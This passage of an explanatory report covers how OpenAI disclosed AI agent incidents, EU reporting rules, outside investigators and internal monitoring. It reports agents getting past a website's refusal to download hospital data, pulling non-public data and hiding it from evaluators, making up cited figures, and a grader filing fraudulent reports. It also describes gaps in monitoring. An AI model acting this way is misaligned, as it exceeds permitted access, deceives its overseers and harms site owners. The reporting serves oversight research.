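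These cases don't show that outsiders usually notice incidents before the provider does. Journalists are more likely to hear of an incident that an outsider finds, while a company may find and stop many others without telling anyone. The delays are also biased because the table can't include incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

### OpenAI's replies

On 4 September, an OpenAI spokesperson told Seetharaman and Satter that the company could not respond to a report it had not seen. Four people had told the reporters that attempts to widen OpenAI's investigation met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. The spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation.

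Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the statement that OpenAI posted the next day. The company considered the wiki activity similar to cases of misalignment it had already described, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, which has an established reporting procedure. But OpenAI wrote that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for misalignment without a security breach.

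Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki. Seetharaman and Satter's sources say officials had known for weeks, but if the visits on 21 June came from staff who understood what they saw, someone at the company had known for two and a half months.

OpenAI's distinction has some merit. The agents filled an almost unused website with text, and treating every such event as a major security breach would make the serious ones harder to notice. But the researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered this attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that. Whatever the developer calls the incident, the owner of a small wiki needs to know whose software is creating thousands of pages.

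### The 19 published cases

OpenAI published a reporting framework and six cases on 16 September. In a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), it admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, and promised to prioritise new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety.

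Several of the six cases involve unseen actions on the web. In one, a user asked a model for a list of large lakes with a web citation. The model had worked out the right answer with a program, so it uploaded a file to the internet without asking and cited that. Another model, looking for figures on earnings in a California county, used an exposed access key but still couldn't get them, so it made them up and named the requested source. OpenAI discovered both cases on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published them almost four months later.

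By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newly disclosed cases all took place in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

OpenAI rated two of those four incidents as critical. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. In the other, a model assigned to look up public information changed an organisation's internal system. It downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables and did not tell its evaluators what it had done, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. As with the train ticket, a self-report would have been useless because the agent left out what it had done,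 but this omission was far more serious.

The list does not show how often agents misbehave. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* cites OpenAI's warning that the first six reports were neither complete nor evidence of how common such incidents are. Global News also reports that the company acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, including an intrusion involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

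METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of AI agent incidents covering several companies. Companies shared two of the entries anonymously. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

### Disclosure rules

No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting "critical safety incidents", but the company did not consider the wiki incident comparable to a security breach.

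The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The deadlines Nolan gives, 15 days or two days for the most severe incidents, come from a code of practice that OpenAI has signed. The code also allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into the code's categories of security breaches and serious harm.

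The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it arrived. OpenAI could have told the Commission before the public knew, or only after Seetharaman and Satter's article. The law requires a report to the authorities, not to the public or to the website's moderator.

Reporting deadlines also do little to speed up detection. Under the code, the reporting period begins when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that discovers an incident after three months and reports it the next day has met the deadline. A rule to address slow detection would have to require providers to monitor their agents and include some way to check that the monitoring works.

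### Limits on outside investigators

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, examine what its agents had done. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment from the company, according to Redwood Research. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

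The investigators had material that the DseWiki researchers lacked, including the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR (2026) lists what was out of scope: earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process and its planned remedies. The report can therefore explain how agents came to join the attack, but it was not intended to establish why OpenAI took so long to notice.

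Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal raised the broader problem that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. He wanted dozens of independent investigators with as much time and access as they needed.

Von Arx and colleagues needed no permission from OpenAI and could choose their own questions, but they could study only what the agents had left in public. They could not tell how many other websites the agents had visited but not written to. An investigator who also had access to OpenAI's logs could look up the runs that matched the public posts. If a post had no matching run, either the log would be incomplete or the attribution would be wrong.

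### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI was already using a model to monitor its internal agents before these incidents became public. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to people for review. Many came from deliberate tests. No conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently, as well as others they had not reported.

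That is a good result, but a comparison with employees' reports cannot reveal what both the employees and the monitor missed. A monitor that performs well on employees' conversations can also miss agents posting on a German wiki during a training run if it doesn't receive the traffic from that run. In a statement that Forlini quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had responded to the hospital case and other incidents by extending its monitoring to all traffic from reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations. This implies that some of that traffic had not been monitored before.

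Automated graders did not reliably catch hidden activity either. When the agent downloaded the hospital data, the model grading its answers marked some correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has argued that such failures can teach agents to cheat, because a grader that misses the cheating still rewards the result. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

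OpenAI has also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. If the block holds, fewer websites will have to deal with agents from test runs. But outsiders will lose the traces that led them to DseWiki, and will depend more on what OpenAI chooses to publish.

### Test runs and customers' agents

The wiki edits, the Hugging Face breach and the cryptocurrency payment came from training or testing, as far as their origin is known. Training and testing can involve thousands of agents working on similar tasks, some with reduced safeguards. These incidents are poor evidence of how often a product like Muse does something its user didn't want.

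The agents on DseWiki were also easier to find than Anna's agent would be, because they wrote in public, gave themselves recognisable names and made thousands of edits on a website that nobody else was using. Anna's agent visits the rail company's website once, under her name, among thousands of other customers. If it joins the mailing list, the only trace on the website is a line in a private database that no search of the public web will find.
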